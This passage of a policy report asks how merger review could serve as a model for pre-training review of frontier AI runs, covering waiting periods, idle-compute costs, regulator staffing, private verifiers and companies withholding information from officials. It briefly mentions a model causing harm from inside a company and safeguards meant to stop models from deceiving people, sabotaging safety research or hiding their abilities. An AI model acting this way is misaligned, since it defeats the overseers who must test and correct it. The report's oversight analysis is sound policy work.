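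Companies can wait just as long for an investigation that ends without any action. These investigations averaged 14.6 months in the third quarter of 2025, longer than those that led to enforcement, according to Mondaq's *Transparency in Merger Enforcement*. Akin reports that the average for investigations closed without a press release fell to 7.9 months the next quarter, as the agencies worked through a backlog.

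The Justice Department has tried to shorten the process. Debevoise's *Justice Department Announces “Expedited” Merger Review Process* (2026) explains that the department's new model timing agreement drops a Biden-era ban on completing a merger until 180 days after the companies comply. Companies can also ask to hand over documents on the most important issues first. About five weeks later, the department decides whether to end the investigation, narrow it or continue in full.

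A 30-day wait for training runs could lengthen in the same ways. A developer that feared an objection would start informal talks months ahead, and officials could repeatedly reject its report as incomplete. The law could reduce the delay from rejections by giving officials five working days to reject a report, after which the 30 days would run regardless.

### Early termination and warning letters

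On February 4, 2021, the American agencies stopped ending the waiting period early for harmless deals. Petrizzi and Johnson, two FTC officials, attributed the decision to the change of administration and an unprecedented number of filings. The FTC expected the suspension to be brief, but it lasted four years (Wise 2025, *Pace Of Early Terminations Suggests Greater M&A Scrutiny*).

The agencies resumed early termination in 2025, but they granted only 29% of requests that fiscal year, compared with 73% to 81% in the past. Part of the gap is because the practice was still suspended for several months of the year. Early termination has always been at the agencies' discretion, and a busy agency can easily give it up because the companies are the ones who have to wait. Lawmakers should therefore choose a waiting period for training runs that developers could tolerate in full.

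In August 2021 the FTC also began sending letters to some companies whose waiting periods were about to end. The letters warned that the investigation was still open and that the companies would complete their mergers at their own risk. They did not change the law, but they made it harder for a company to treat the FTC's silence as approval.

An AI regulator could send developers warning letters like the FTC's. If it had the power to stop a run, its warnings might carry more weight than the FTC's, because halting a computation is much easier than separating two merged companies.

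### What counts as starting early?

In July 2021 Verdun Oil agreed to buy its competitor EP Energy for $1.4 billion. Verdun's sister company, XCL Resources, was to take over EP's operations in Utah. The companies filed their merger reports, but their contract gave the buyers immediate control over much of EP's business. According to the government's complaint, published in the Federal Register (2025), XCL stopped EP from drilling new wells for about three weeks. EP also had to ask permission for any spending above $250,000, and Verdun told it to raise some customers' prices.

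The halt in drilling contributed to shortages at EP that autumn, when oil prices were rising sharply. The companies changed the contract in October, after 94 days. The FTC later allowed the purchase on condition that they sell all of EP's Utah operations.

In January 2025 the three companies agreed to pay $5.68 million, about 0.4% of the purchase price. The Justice Department's *Oil Companies to Pay Record Civil Penalty* describes this as a record for gun-jumping. Gibson Dunn's *FTC Secures Record Gun Jumping Penalty* (2025) warns that many of the buyers' approval rights were typical of oil and gas contracts, so a company could break the rule by following ordinary practice. The penalty for skipping the filing can be higher. Collins lists a 2026 case in which Edwards Lifesciences and Genesis paid a combined $12 million for avoiding it.

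Developers would face the same difficulty, because they use a lot of compute before the main run to test chips, prepare data and train small models to choose a design. A waiting rule should allow all of this and prohibit only the main run. It could define the main run as starting once the developer has used more than 1% of the planned compute to train the reported model.

The penalty would also have to be much higher than merger law's $53,088 a day, because idling a large chip cluster can cost far more.

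### The price of an idle cluster

Suppose a developer has 100,000 accelerators, the specialized chips used for training, and each costs $2 an hour to rent. If they all stand idle, the daily cost is

100,000 × $2 × 24 = $4.8 million

A 30-day wait would cost $144 million. At the speeds assumed earlier, these chips could carry out a run of about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 60 days for $288 million, so the wait would raise the cost of that run by half. If the penalty were the same as for mergers, a developer would save money by starting at once and paying about $1.6 million in fines.

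The rental price in this example is realistic. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year rental contract for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. At those prices, a 30-day wait would cost between $122 million and $169 million.

But the chips need not stand idle. The developer could use them to serve customers or run smaller experiments, and when chips are scarce it could rent them out. More importantly, it could report the run before the cluster was ready. If W is the waiting period in days and L is the number of days between the report and the planned start, the cost of idle chips is

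(W − L) × $4.8 million

whenever L is less than W, and zero otherwise. A developer that reported 20 days before the planned start would lose 10 days, or $48 million. One that reported 45 days before would lose nothing, apart from the cost of writing the report. If officials extended the review to 9.9 months, the average for a serious American merger investigation, an idle cluster would cost about $1.4 billion.

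The drawback of reporting early is that plans change. American merger law gives companies a year to close a deal once the waiting period ends. A training report could stay valid for less time, perhaps six months, and the developer would update it if the plan changed. Only a large change, such as a doubling of compute or a move to a less secure data center, would require a new waiting period.

### What officials could learn in 30 days

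Merger staff rely heavily on customers, who already know the products and can say whether they have other suppliers. A model that has not been trained has no users, so the closest equivalents are the developer's safety staff, the outside testers it has hired and the operator of the data center. Officials could interview all of them within a month.

Security is the most useful thing to examine before the run, because it is already in place and officials can test it. They could check who has access to the weights and have specialists try to break in. Belfield suggests help from government security agencies. Arranging that would take longer than 30 days, which is another reason to report early.

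Officials could also test the developer's previous model. If it already gave some help to people trying to make a biological weapon, a successor trained with five times the compute would deserve close attention. After a few reports, officials could compare each developer's earlier forecasts with what its models turned out to do, and give less weight to forecasts from developers that were often wrong.

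The last thing to settle before the run is which test results would make the developer stop. The developer will agree to these limits more readily before it has a promising model to lose.

Officials could learn the rest only from checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Tests on a checkpoint can show whether the model is learning faster than expected or has acquired an ability that nobody forecast. But a checkpoint from the first stage of training may be bad at following instructions, so testers can underestimate it. Developers later use reinforcement learning to teach the model to carry out tasks, and dangerous abilities may become visible only at that stage. Officials who review a model halfway through the first stage could therefore find nothing wrong, even if the model later proves dangerous.

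### Can a training run be undone?

Unlike a completed merger, a training run is easy to stop, which is a good argument against a long wait before training. A developer can halt the run on any day, and can delete the finished model or keep it off the market, so officials who discover a problem three weeks after the start still have time to act.

It does not apply to theft, because a thief who has copied the weights keeps the model whatever officials order later. Nor does it apply to harm that a model does from inside the company, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Both risks grow during the run. The weights are worth little in the first week and may be extremely valuable by the end. Officials therefore need to know before the run starts that security will be good enough, but they can leave some other questions about the model until later.

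A run also becomes harder to stop as the developer spends more on it. Canceling the example's 60-day run before it begins saves the developer $288 million. By day 50 the developer has spent $240 million, and another $48 million will give it a finished model that may earn billions. The developer will then fight a stop order much harder, and officials may be reluctant to waste so much money. An early review lets the developer and the regulator discuss changes while they are still cheap.

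### One wait or several reviews

A single wait before the start is simple, and the developer knows when it will end. But it puts the whole review at the point when officials know least about the model. Belfield proposes independent evaluations throughout training instead. Combined with a short initial wait, a series of reviews might look like this:

| When | What officials could examine | What they might require |
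|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the start | Plans, security, forecasts, the previous model | Better security before training begins |
| Partway through the first stage | Compute used, early test results | An explanation of any surprise |
| During reinforcement learning | A model that can carry out tasks | A pause if it crosses an agreed danger threshold |
| Before internal use | The model's abilities and the limits on its access | Tighter limits |
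| Before release | The finished model and its safeguards | More tests, safeguards or training |

Most of these reviews need not interrupt the run. Testers can work on a copy of the model while training continues, and the developer would pause only if the results were alarming. A three-day pause would cost $14.4 million at the rate used above. The model could keep improving while the testers work, so the developer should have to immediately report any result near a danger threshold.

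Holding several reviews would also let officials ask for less each time. American second requests are very large partly because the agency can issue only one. An official who knows that another review is coming in six weeks can ask a few questions now and leave the rest for later. The Justice Department's expedited process is based on similar reasoning, though Debevoise points out that the department may still demand everything afterward.

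Developers could reasonably worry that five reviews would mean five chances for delay. Deadlines would help, as would a rule that officials cannot reopen a settled question without new evidence. Developers also change their methods during a run, so a detailed schedule in the statute would soon be out of date. A better law would require reviews at these general stages and let each developer propose the exact dates in its report.

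### When the regulator misses its deadline

OpenAI's June 2026 plan grants permission automatically if CAISI misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests a time-limited extension instead, though it accepts that OpenAI's design serves the legitimate purpose of avoiding a single government censor between a company and the public. Eight days after OpenAI's plan, Anthropic published a rival plan, modeled on aviation regulation, that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

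Merger control has used default clearance for decades in Europe and the United States. It works because officials can gain time through tools such as second requests and timing agreements, and because the American agencies can still sue after a deal closes. An AI law that copied the deadline without these powers would be much weaker than the HSR Act.

Default clearance is also less dangerous before training than before release. If officials miss the deadline for a pre-training report, they can still examine the model at the next checkpoint. After a missed release deadline, the model may reach millions of people, and nobody can take back published weights. The institute similarly points out that legal liability can punish a company after a catastrophe but can't undo the damage.

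A reasonable rule for the start of training would allow one 30-day extension if a senior official gave written reasons. After 60 days the developer could begin unless officials had obtained a court order or used an emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act. The developer would know the longest possible wait in advance and could report early enough to avoid idle time. If the agency missed its deadline before a release, the wait should be extended again for a short period, which a judge could end if the agency was stalling.

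### Would delay help competitors?

*M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026), by the App Association, a technology trade group, argues that AI needs large, irreversible investments and that companies postpone them when policy is uncertain. It adds that when review delays a deal for data, staff or computing power by months or years, the delay can prevent an innovation altogether. This argument about mergers applies at least as well to training, because a model that is several months late may already be out of date.

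Some researchers reply that slowing American companies would slow their Chinese competitors too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distill and less valuable algorithms and weights to steal. This is plausible for a company that depends on copying, but much less so for one that makes its own advances, because it could use the time to catch up.

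Neither argument applies much to a 30-day wait. Developers who plan for it can complete it while they prepare, so it delays nothing, and it applies equally to every American company above the threshold. An investigation, by contrast, makes one developer wait while its domestic competitors can keep training. The App Association's objection becomes stronger the longer such investigations last.

Long delays would be easier to defend if other countries imposed them too. The think tank IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. It recommends that the US government use its talks with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability gains and to prepare ways of verifying them.

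## How many staff and how much money would review take?

A regulator could probably review every large American training run with a few dozen specialists, but that depends heavily on how much work a thorough review takes. The FTC and the Department of Justice (DOJ) receive about 2,000 merger reports a year, set most aside after a quick look and investigate 40 to 60 in depth. An AI regulator would receive far fewer reports, from a handful of companies. But it could set few of them aside quickly, and few people are able to judge them.

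### From 2,006 deals to 18 enforcement actions

Companies reported 2,006 deals in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. The buyer and seller usually file separately, so these deals produced 3,851 filings.

| Stage | Deals | Share of eligible deals |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 2,006 | |
| Eligible for a second request | 1,944 | 100% |
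| Initial investigation | 189 | 9.7% |
| Second request | 41 | 2.1% |
| Enforcement action | 16, plus 2 unreported deals | 0.8% |

The last row doesn't cover exactly the same deals as the others, because some investigations run from one year into the next. Of the 18 enforcement actions, five were lawsuits and five were settlements. The companies abandoned the deal in four of the remaining cases and restructured it in the other four.

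Deal size helps officials decide which deals to investigate. Of the 542 eligible deals below $300 million, only four led to a second request. Of the 19 above $10 billion, ten led to an initial investigation and four to a second request. A frontier training run would resemble those 19 deals more than the other 1,925.

### Staff, budgets and fees

Seventeen people at the FTC run the notification program and 224 work on merger enforcement, according to staffing plans in the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. That is about 227 filings a year for each person in the program, or roughly one every working day. Those plans assume the FTC's 2025 funding of $425.7 million, but Congress gave it only $383.6 million for 2026. With that smaller budget, the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* had planned for 549 people on competition work instead of 600.

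In its *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission*, the DOJ's Antitrust Division asks for $244.8 million and 776 positions, 434 of them for lawyers. About 40% of its spending goes to criminal cases, such as price-fixing. The submission describes a serious backlog in processing evidence. The division reviewed 343 terabytes of data in fiscal year 2025, up from 158 in 2022. Documents often wait several weeks before lawyers can read them, and senior officials meet routinely to decide which to load next. An agency asking for money has a reason to stress such problems, but the growth in data is easy to believe.

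Merging companies pay for much of this through filing fees, which in 2026 range from $35,000 to $2.46 million, depending on the price of the deal. In fiscal year 2025 the fees brought in $564 million, while the two agencies' antitrust work, including criminal cases, cost $462 million. The 66 deals in the highest fee band accounted for 28% of the fees. A 2022 law had raised the fees for large deals. Under the old fees, the fiscal 2025 filings would have brought in about $310 million.

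Congress decides how much of their fee revenue the agencies may spend. The Department of Justice expects its 2027 budget, if Congress agrees, to give the Antitrust Division access to $41.5 million in surplus fees from that year and $61 million from earlier years. But more money does not guarantee more expertise. Steptoe's *Antitrust Lawyer Migrations* notes that the number of federal antitrust lawyers has fallen even though the funds available may be rising.

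In its budget request, the FTC estimates that its antitrust work saved consumers $3.7 billion in fiscal year 2025, about 17 times what the work cost. This is the agency's own estimate, so it should be treated with some caution. Wollmann's dialysis study also suggests that staff cost little compared with the harm they can prevent, since it put the agency's extra cost at only $10 million.

### When filings doubled

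Reported deals rose from 1,637 in fiscal year 2020 to 3,520 in 2021. Part of the jump was a recovery from the start of the pandemic, when companies reported 57 deals in one month, but the 2021 total was also far above the 2,089 reported in 2019. The National Law Review reported that in August 2021 the FTC complained of a "tidal wave of merger filings" that was straining its capacity to investigate before the legal deadlines.

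Second requests did not keep up with the number of eligible deals. The agencies issued them in 3.0% of eligible deals in 2020, 1.9% in 2021 and 1.6% in 2022. At the 2020 rate, they would have issued about 104 in 2021 and 92 in 2022, but they issued 66 and 47.

Officials' workload may explain some of the shortfall of about 80 full investigations. But the extra deals might have been less worrying than the usual ones, in which case the rate of full investigations would have fallen even if officials had had enough time. Workload alone also explains the later figures poorly. Filings dropped to 1,805 in 2023, yet the rate recovered only to 2.1%. It returned to 3.0% in 2024 and fell to 2.1% again in 2025, although the number of filings barely changed between those two years. Officials' priorities and the kinds of deals companies propose evidently matter too.

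A slower version of the same pattern appeared in the 2010s. *The state of U.S. federal antitrust enforcement* (Kades, 2019) found that merger filings rose by almost 80% between 2010 and 2018 while enforcement actions stayed at around 40 a year. Over the same period, the agencies' funding fell 18% after inflation. Kades does not claim that the drop in funding kept enforcement flat, but he points out that a staff shortage would be hard to see in the statistics. A busy agency may open fewer investigations or accept weaker settlements without dropping a case it would plainly have won.

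A cleaner test of whether staff numbers matter came in 2013, when the DOJ closed four of the Antitrust Division's seven field offices to save money, not because of anything local companies had done. *The Effect of Antitrust Enforcement on Venture Capital Investments* (2023) cites research showing that antitrust filings then fell sharply in the 23 states and territories those offices had covered, with no similar drop elsewhere. This is good evidence that losing investigators reduces enforcement, but the offices mainly handled criminal cases and other misconduct, so it is only indirect evidence about merger review.

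### The bodies that would review training runs

Three public bodies already do related work, with very different legal powers. CAISI, in the United States, tests models under voluntary agreements and cannot demand a developer's plans or stop a training run. Congress provided up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, for fiscal year 2024.

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest powers. The Commission can require documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and impose fines. When it set up the office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, but they have to help apply the whole AI Act, not only the rules for the largest models.

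The UK AI Security Institute grew out of a government task force that began with £100 million in 2023. It employs technical researchers and tests models before release, but it depends on developers' cooperation because it has no legal power to compel them. These are all starting figures, so they are a poor guide to what each body can do in late 2026. The difference in powers has lasted longer. The London institute was set up mainly for research, while the Brussels office has to enforce a law.

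American lawmakers have not settled how to pay for more review. The Great American AI Act draft would have authorized $100 million a year, ten times the maximum CAISI's predecessor could receive in 2024, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. The July text of the FRONTIER Act appropriates no money for the extra work it would give the Commerce Department. If the department had to do this work with its existing staff, the bill's emergency powers would be of little use, because someone has to understand a model well enough to write the findings that justify an order.

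### A caseload example

The number of staff needed to review pre-training reports depends on four things:

staff-years = N × (s + d × m) ÷ 12

N is the number of reports a year, s is the staff-months spent screening each one, d is the share of reports that need a deep review, and m is the extra staff-months each deep review takes.

For N, the forecasts discussed earlier imply about 34 new models above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2028. Suppose that screening takes one staff-month, half the runs need a deep review, and each deep review takes 24 staff-months, or six people for four months. That would have to cover security checks before the run and tests during it. The regulator would then need

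34 × (1 + 0.5 × 24) ÷ 12 ≈ 37 staff-years

every year. The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at their middle values.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Staff-years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a year | 17 | 34 | 68 | 18 to 74 |
| Staff-months to screen each report | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 35 to 43 |
| Share needing deep review | 2% | 50% | 100% | 4 to 71 |
| Staff-months for each deep review | 6 | 24 | 120 | 11 to 173 |

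The low estimate for the number of reports is the forecast for 2026, and the high estimate allows for failed runs and models that are never released. The low estimate for the share of reports needing deep review is the rate of second requests for mergers. The middle estimate for that share is a guess, although more than half of the mergers above $10 billion received at least an initial investigation.

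The length of a deep review makes the most difference and is the hardest figure to estimate. Merger enforcement gives a rough upper value. If the FTC's 224 merger staff spent all their time on the 20 second requests it issued in fiscal year 2025, each would take about 134 staff-months. At the 30 it issued in 2024, each would take about 90. Both figures are too high for the second request alone, because the same staff also carry out initial investigations and take cases to court. At the low end, METR's investigation of the July 2026 intrusion had three named authors, who spent six days at OpenAI, which suggests that a few experts with good access can answer a narrow question quickly.

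Review could take one person if all four assumptions are at their low values, or about 700 people if all are at their high values, which is more staff than the FTC has planned for all its competition work. A government that wanted a better estimate should start by running a few trial reviews and recording the hours they take, which would help much more than a more precise forecast of the number of runs.

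### Why triage matters less

In the middle case, deep reviews take 12 of every 13 staff-months. Eliminating the initial screening would save fewer than three staff-years. A merger agency could never investigate every deal, so it benefits greatly from a form that helps it set aside nine in ten. An AI regulator could read every report carefully, but it would have more trouble finding people who can tell whether a developer's security would stop a skilled thief, or whether a test for dangerous biological knowledge was any good.

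Some months would also be much busier than average. Seventeen deep reviews a year is about 1.4 a month, but if their timing were random, four or more would begin in the same month about once every 18 months. They would probably cluster more than that, because developers often receive new generations of chips at about the same time. If a quarter of each deep review had to fit into a 30-day wait, four at once would occupy 24 of the 37 staff. The regulator might have only two or three specialists in biological weapons, and all four reviews could need them. If the law also let developers start training when the deadline passed, some runs could go ahead unexamined because the regulator had too few experts of one kind.

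A merger agency can handle a surge in filings by moving lawyers from one industry to another, but a cybersecurity specialist cannot easily take over a biological assessment. An AI regulator would therefore need some spare staff in each specialty, or agreements to borrow people from national laboratories and security agencies.

### What the review would cost

The FTC's 2027 budget request works out to about $355,000 for each person on competition work, including support staff and overhead. At that rate, 37 people would cost $13 million a year. If technical specialists and the computing power for their tests doubled the cost per person, the total would be $26 million. The $100 million a year in the Great American AI Act draft would pay for about 280 people at the FTC's rate, or 140 at twice that rate.

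Developers could pay for this through fees, as merging companies do, but fees at the merger rates would not raise enough. The 60-day run in the earlier example cost $288 million, and the fee for a merger of that value is $110,000. At that rate, 34 reports would bring in only $3.7 million. To raise $26 million, the regulator would have to charge about $770,000 per report, or 0.27% of the cost of the run. That fee would be small compared with the $4.8 million a day that an idle cluster could cost the developer.

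Salaries are a more serious obstacle than the total budget. The normal federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, and leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. Special pay authority, which lets an agency exceed the normal scale for certain jobs, would narrow the gap. Raising the pay of 40 specialists from $200,000 to $400,000 would cost $8 million a year. Those salaries still wouldn't match what the companies offer, so the agency would have to rely partly on people who want to do public work for a few years. It would also need to hire them quickly, because a specialist with other offers is unlikely to wait six months for an answer.

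### Private verifiers

Private companies, such as the licensed verification organizations in the FRONTIER Act or the outside evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill, could do part of the work. They can offer higher salaries than the government and expand as the number of developers grows, without waiting for Congress to provide more money.

A verifier may be lenient with a company whose fees it depends on. Suppose a verifier has four clients, each providing a quarter of its income. If it reports that one client's security is inadequate, that client may choose another verifier next year, and the first will have to dismiss staff. An accounting firm with thousands of clients can lose one more easily. Competition could make this worse, because new verifiers might win business by being less demanding. Credit rating agencies faced a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks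 that sold complicated mortgage investments also paid for the ratings.

Merger control has a partial solution. When companies promise to sell part of a business, the government sometimes requires a monitoring trustee, an outsider who checks that they keep their promises. The DOJ Antitrust Division obtained one in 2023 in a merger of two large makers of door locks. The companies normally pay the trustee, but the government chooses or approves the person, and the companies cannot dismiss the trustee for an unwelcome report. An AI law could likewise let the regulator assign verifiers to developers for fixed terms and pay them from a common fund. Developers could not choose a verifier they trusted with their secrets, so they should be able to object to one for good reason, such as its work for a competitor.

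Verifiers would reduce the regulator's workload but could not replace its own experts. Without staff who can judge a technical assessment, the regulator could not tell a careful verifier from a careless one. Its experts could check a sample of assessments, perhaps by repeating one in five, and the regulator could withdraw the licenses of verifiers that had missed serious problems.

### Would a small agency come to depend on the developers?

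The same objection applies to the regulator. A small agency would deal with the same few companies every month. It would need their models for its tests, their engineers to explain new methods and perhaps their former employees to fill its vacancies. Its staff might hope to work for those companies later. Officials could unintentionally start to see the risks as the developers do. Merger officials face less of this pressure because most companies they deal with file only occasionally, and customers and competitors give them other views of the same market.

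Part of the reply is that the government already depends on the developers, and depends on them more when it has no experts of its own. CAISI and the UK institute can test a model before release only if the company agrees. A legal right to information and access would reduce that dependence, because officials could ask awkward questions without worrying that the company would withdraw their access.

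Relying on fees could also bias the agency's decisions. If five developers filed all the reports and the agency kept the fees, each developer would provide about a fifth of the agency's income. An official might then hesitate to stop a run that would bring in a fee. The FTC mostly avoids this problem because Congress sets its total budget and taxpayers make up the difference when fees fall short. Approving or blocking one merger therefore has no direct effect on the FTC's funds.

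It is harder to keep officials independent of companies that might later hire them. A two-year ban on joining a company they had reviewed would help, but it would also discourage specialists from taking the job, because so few other employers need their skills. A shorter ban, combined with rotating which companies staff review and publishing the reasons for major decisions, would give less protection but deter fewer applicants. The regulator could also seek opinions from academic researchers, competing developers and the reviewed company's own employees.

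AI tools could become another source of dependence. In March 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department asked how much these tools were reducing the cost of answering second requests. An AI regulator would need fewer staff if it used such tools to read thousands of pages of test results, but the best models come from the companies it would be reviewing. It should at least use a competitor's model to examine each developer's report and have people check the important conclusions.

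## Can a regulator trust what firms file?

A regulator can usually trust a fact that it can check against another record, such as a signed contract or a bill for computer chips. It has less reason to trust a company's own account of its plans and risks. Merging companies have kept information from officials by saying nothing about deals they didn't have to report, leaving documents out of their filings, and writing documents with officials in mind. There is good statistical evidence that companies stay silent about such deals, and there are a few well-documented cases of missing documents, but there is very little evidence about documents written with officials in mind. AI developers' first safety reports have raised similar problems, although outsiders have not seen most of the private reports.

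### Deals that companies kept quiet

When a merger is too small to require a filing, officials can still learn of it from the news or from the buyer's disclosures to investors. American securities law requires a listed company to publish a notice, called an Item 2 report, soon after it completes a purchase worth at least 10% of its own assets. Barrios and Wollmann (2022), in *A New Era of Midnight Mergers*, used this rule to test whether companies avoid publicity for mergers that might be illegal. They compared deals from 2002 to 2016 that fell just above and just below the 10% cutoff, which should be similar except in how often the buyer publishes a notice.

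At the cutoff, the share of deals with a notice jumped by 34 percentage points, and the share that combined two rivals fell by 11 points. The notice made a difference only in the deals that responded to the rule, so Barrios and Wollmann divided one figure by the other:

11 ÷ 34 ≈ 0.32

Among those deals, having to publish a notice reduced the share of mergers between rivals by about 32 percentage points. Among mergers large enough to need a filing, notices also jumped at the cutoff, but the share of mergers between rivals did not fall. The government already knew about these larger deals, so it learned nothing new from a notice to investors.

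In the online appendix to *A New Era of Midnight Mergers* (2023), Barrios and Wollmann found no cluster of deals just below the 10% cutoff, unlike the cluster below the merger filing threshold. They attribute the difference to how companies must calculate the price. When reporting to investors, a company must count an earn-out at its expected value, and independent auditors check the figures. Under the merger rules, the buyer's board decides whether the earn-out is likely to be paid, then counts all or none of it. A compute figure that only the developer's managers have seen would be closer to the board's estimate than to the audited figure.

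Barrios and Wollmann also estimated how much merger activity companies never made public. Accounting rules require a listed company to report the total cash it spent on acquisitions each year, even if it announced none of the deals. If a company spent $100 million and its announced deals add up to $70 million, it must have spent $30 million on others. Across all listed companies, the undisclosed deals totaled $2.3 trillion over 15 years, or more than 30% of all mergers by value and 77% by number. Most of these deals were probably harmless, but they were especially common in local services such as healthcare, where a small purchase can remove the only competitor.

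Wollmann's 2023 follow-up to his study of the 2001 threshold change suggests that companies chose not to publish deal prices partly because of antitrust law. Before 2001, the numbers of deals with and without a published price rose and fell together. By 2011, the number without one had risen nearly 50% relative to the number with one. Wollmann worked out the missing prices from company accounts, and most were between $10 million and $100 million, so many of these deals would have needed a filing under the old threshold.

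Counting them raises his estimate of the business affected by exempt mergers between rivals from $273 billion to $658 billion. The higher figure is rough because he could infer prices only for some listed buyers' deals and had to assume that other deals were similar. The evidence that nondisclosure increased after 2001 is stronger.

An AI developer could respond in the same way to a call-in power, which would give it another reason to stop publishing its compute.

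### Missing documents

Companies that file must give American officials some of their internal papers. Item 4(c) of the merger form covers studies, surveys, analyses and reports that officers or directors used to evaluate the deal's effect on markets, market shares, competitors or sales growth. Item 4(d), added in 2011, covers sales brochures for the target, certain advice from bankers and consultants, and papers on the savings or extra revenue the companies expect. Officials value these papers because managers wrote them to decide whether to spend money and so had a reason to be accurate.

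In the largest case about missing papers, the Justice Department sued the private equity firm KKR in January 2025 over at least 16 deals from 2021 and 2022. According to Cooley's *DOJ Announces ‘Historic’ $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026), the complaint alleged that KKR altered documents in eight deals, left out required documents in ten, and failed to file at all for two. Some deals had more than one problem. In announcing the suit, the Justice Department (2025) described a KKR employee who deleted a passage from a document before submitting it. KKR had repeatedly certified that its filings complied with the law, and in many cases it identified the missing papers only when investigators asked.

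KKR denied the claims and in June 2025 asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the government was trying to expand the filing requirements (Koenig, *KKR Says DOJ Merger Notice Suit Rewrites HSR Act*, 2025). On August 26, 2026, the two sides announced a proposed settlement of $250 million, more than 20 times the previous record. KKR still disputes the department's account and does not admit wrongdoing (MLex, *KKR to pay record $250M fine to US DOJ*, 2026). A judge must still approve the settlement, and KKR has said that outside law firms would reimburse it (*KKR Agreed a Record $250 Million Civil Penalty for HSR Filing Violations*, 2026).

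The department had originally sought more than $650 million. At the current maximum of $53,088 a day, that equals about 12,200 days of violations, or roughly two years for each of the 16 deals. Penalties can grow this large because a company that leaves out a document remains in violation until it corrects the filing.

Because the case settled, no court decided whether KKR had deliberately misled anyone. The case also cannot show how common such omissions are. Officials reading a filing within 30 days usually cannot tell that a document is missing, and in this case they found out through an investigation that most companies never face. In October 2026 the European Commission alleged that KKR might also have given it incorrect or misleading information about its $23.7 billion purchase of the Italian network company NetCo, according to Law360's *EU Says PE Firm KKR May Have Misled Merger Review*.

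The European case most relevant to AI dates from 2014, when Facebook bought WhatsApp. Facebook told the Commission that it could not reliably match its users' accounts with WhatsApp accounts automatically, and the Commission cleared the deal. In 2016, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook profiles. The Commission concluded that the matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known it. In May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million, well under 1% of the purchase price. Facebook said its mistakes were not intentional.

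Facebook's statement was about what its engineers could do, and officials had no easy way to test it. Much of a pre-training report would be similar statements. The Commission left the clearance in place because it had not relied on the matching claim alone. It learned of the problem only because WhatsApp changed its policy in public. A developer that used a model only internally might never have to make a similar public change.

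### Writing for the regulator

Lawyers think about what officials might notice. Barrios and Wollmann quote a 2017 guide in which lawyers describe clients worrying about "detection risk", the chance that anyone will notice a deal's competitive importance. Another guide, from 2013, warns that a press release or newspaper article can alert the agencies. But this advice is about whether to announce a deal, and it does not show that lawyers change what executives write in the papers they later file.

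Better evidence comes from outside merger review. In the government's case against Google over internet search, Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that the company had trained employees to avoid certain antitrust terms in their messages. He criticized its efforts to avoid leaving a paper trail but did not penalize it for them. Law firms commonly train clients to write carefully about competition. Some of this training is reasonable, since an employee who boasts about "crushing" a rival may just be trying to impress a manager.

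Nobody appears to have measured how much such advice changes merger filings. A researcher would need to compare the papers companies filed with what their executives thought, and careful drafting hides the difference. The KKR complaint is an exception because investigators could compare two versions of the same document. Officials should assume that companies write some documents with the regulator in mind, though they don't know how much this distorts the filings.

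### The longer American form

In June 2023 the FTC tried to get better information by proposing that firms file more of it, in the first major revision of the merger form in more than four decades. It argued that deals had become more complicated, that staff using the old form had to guess how the companies competed, and that 30 days was too short to find out by other means. Congress had also told it to collect information about subsidies from certain foreign governments.

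In October 2024, the commissioners unanimously adopted a final version that was shorter than the proposal. It dropped a demand for most drafts of deal documents and a section on workers. But companies still had to describe where their products overlapped, explain their reasons for the deal, and provide papers prepared by or for the person leading the deal team. They also had to provide some regular business plans and reports that discussed competition, even if these weren't written for the deal.

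The FTC estimated that the average time to prepare a filing would rise from 37 hours to 105, and that companies with overlapping products would need about 121 extra hours. At the average increase of 68 hours, the 3,851 filings from fiscal year 2025 would have taken about 262,000 extra hours, or a year of full-time work for about 130 people. At an illustrative $600 an hour, the extra cost would be about $41,000 a filing and $157 million a year.

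The new form took effect on February 10, 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had sued a month earlier, objecting that the FTC was imposing these costs on thousands of harmless deals to learn more about a few suspicious ones. Companies also complained that they would have to define overlaps and explain their competitive position before studying the question properly, and that officials could later use a hurried answer against them.

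After the Texas court's ruling in February 2026, companies went back to the older form, and in March the agencies asked for comments on what should replace it.

The longer form asked for both existing business plans and new descriptions of competition. Plans written before the deal are hard to tailor to officials, and a company can copy them with little effort. The descriptions take many hours to prepare, and lawyers will naturally write them to help their client. An agency designing a pre-training report could therefore ask for existing plans and leave out most requests for new descriptions.

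### California's first year

SB 53 gives AI developers a lot of freedom over what they report. They write their own safety frameworks, and the law requires them to follow those frameworks and describe their risks honestly. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes this as a way to produce evidence about AI risk without fixing detailed rules too early. It recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. But *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance. The attorney general can investigate a company that looks suspicious, but no one routinely inspects the rest.

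A dispute over California's new AI safety law began within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that its own framework required for such models. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that these safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

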